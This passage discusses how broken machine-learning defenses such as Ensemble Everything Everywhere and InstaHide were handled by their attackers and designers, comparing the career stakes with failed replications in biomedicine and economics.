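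An attacker who makes a mistake can usually correct it without much damage to anyone. Tramèr and colleagues reported breaking the defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere, but one of its designers found a coding error in the attack. According to posts on Tramèr's Bluesky account (2024), the attack had changed pixel values by 20 times the usual limit of 8 levels out of 255. No model could withstand changes that large. The attackers confirmed the error and apologized. They still thought the defense was much weaker than claimed and put its accuracy at no more than about 15% on small color photographs.

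### Does a break threaten only the method?

One explanation for the difference between the fields is that a break threatens a method, while a fraud charge threatens a person's livelihood. InstaHide, the method for hiding private training images, mostly supports this. Carlini and colleagues broke it in 2020 with about $20 of computing. A month later, InstaHide won second place in the Bell Labs Prize, worth $50,000 according to Princeton University's *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team*. Carlini (2020), in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, called the award "a grave error" but praised InstaHide's first author, a doctoral student, for careful experiments and clear code.

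But Carlini also criticized the designers' conduct, complaining that they had not withdrawn from the competition or posted his solution on their public challenge page. Within two days he added that they had told the prize committee about his attack and had now posted the solution. Outsiders could test his claims about the method by running his code, but they could not check what the designers had told the committee.

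In biomedicine, people can lose a position without a finding of misconduct. Tessier-Lavigne stepped down, and Ohio State removed Croce as a department chair although it concluded that the lapses in his laboratory did not amount to misconduct.

Economics fits the explanation less well. Coupé and Reed, in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, compared 204 replicated studies with similar papers and found no evidence that a negative replication reduced citations of the original. If authors don't lose citations, their anger at replicators is puzzling. They may fear that a failed replication will hurt their chances of a job or promotion, which citation counts wouldn't show, or they may dislike being corrected in public.

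Designers of broken defenses may have similar fears. Nearly all those whose defenses Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 agreed that the attacks worked, but the breaks may still have harmed them. A designer looking for a first academic job could lose an offer because of a break, and the attack paper wouldn't mention it. A better test of harm would compare the careers of junior designers whose defenses failed with those of similar researchers whose work nobody attacked.
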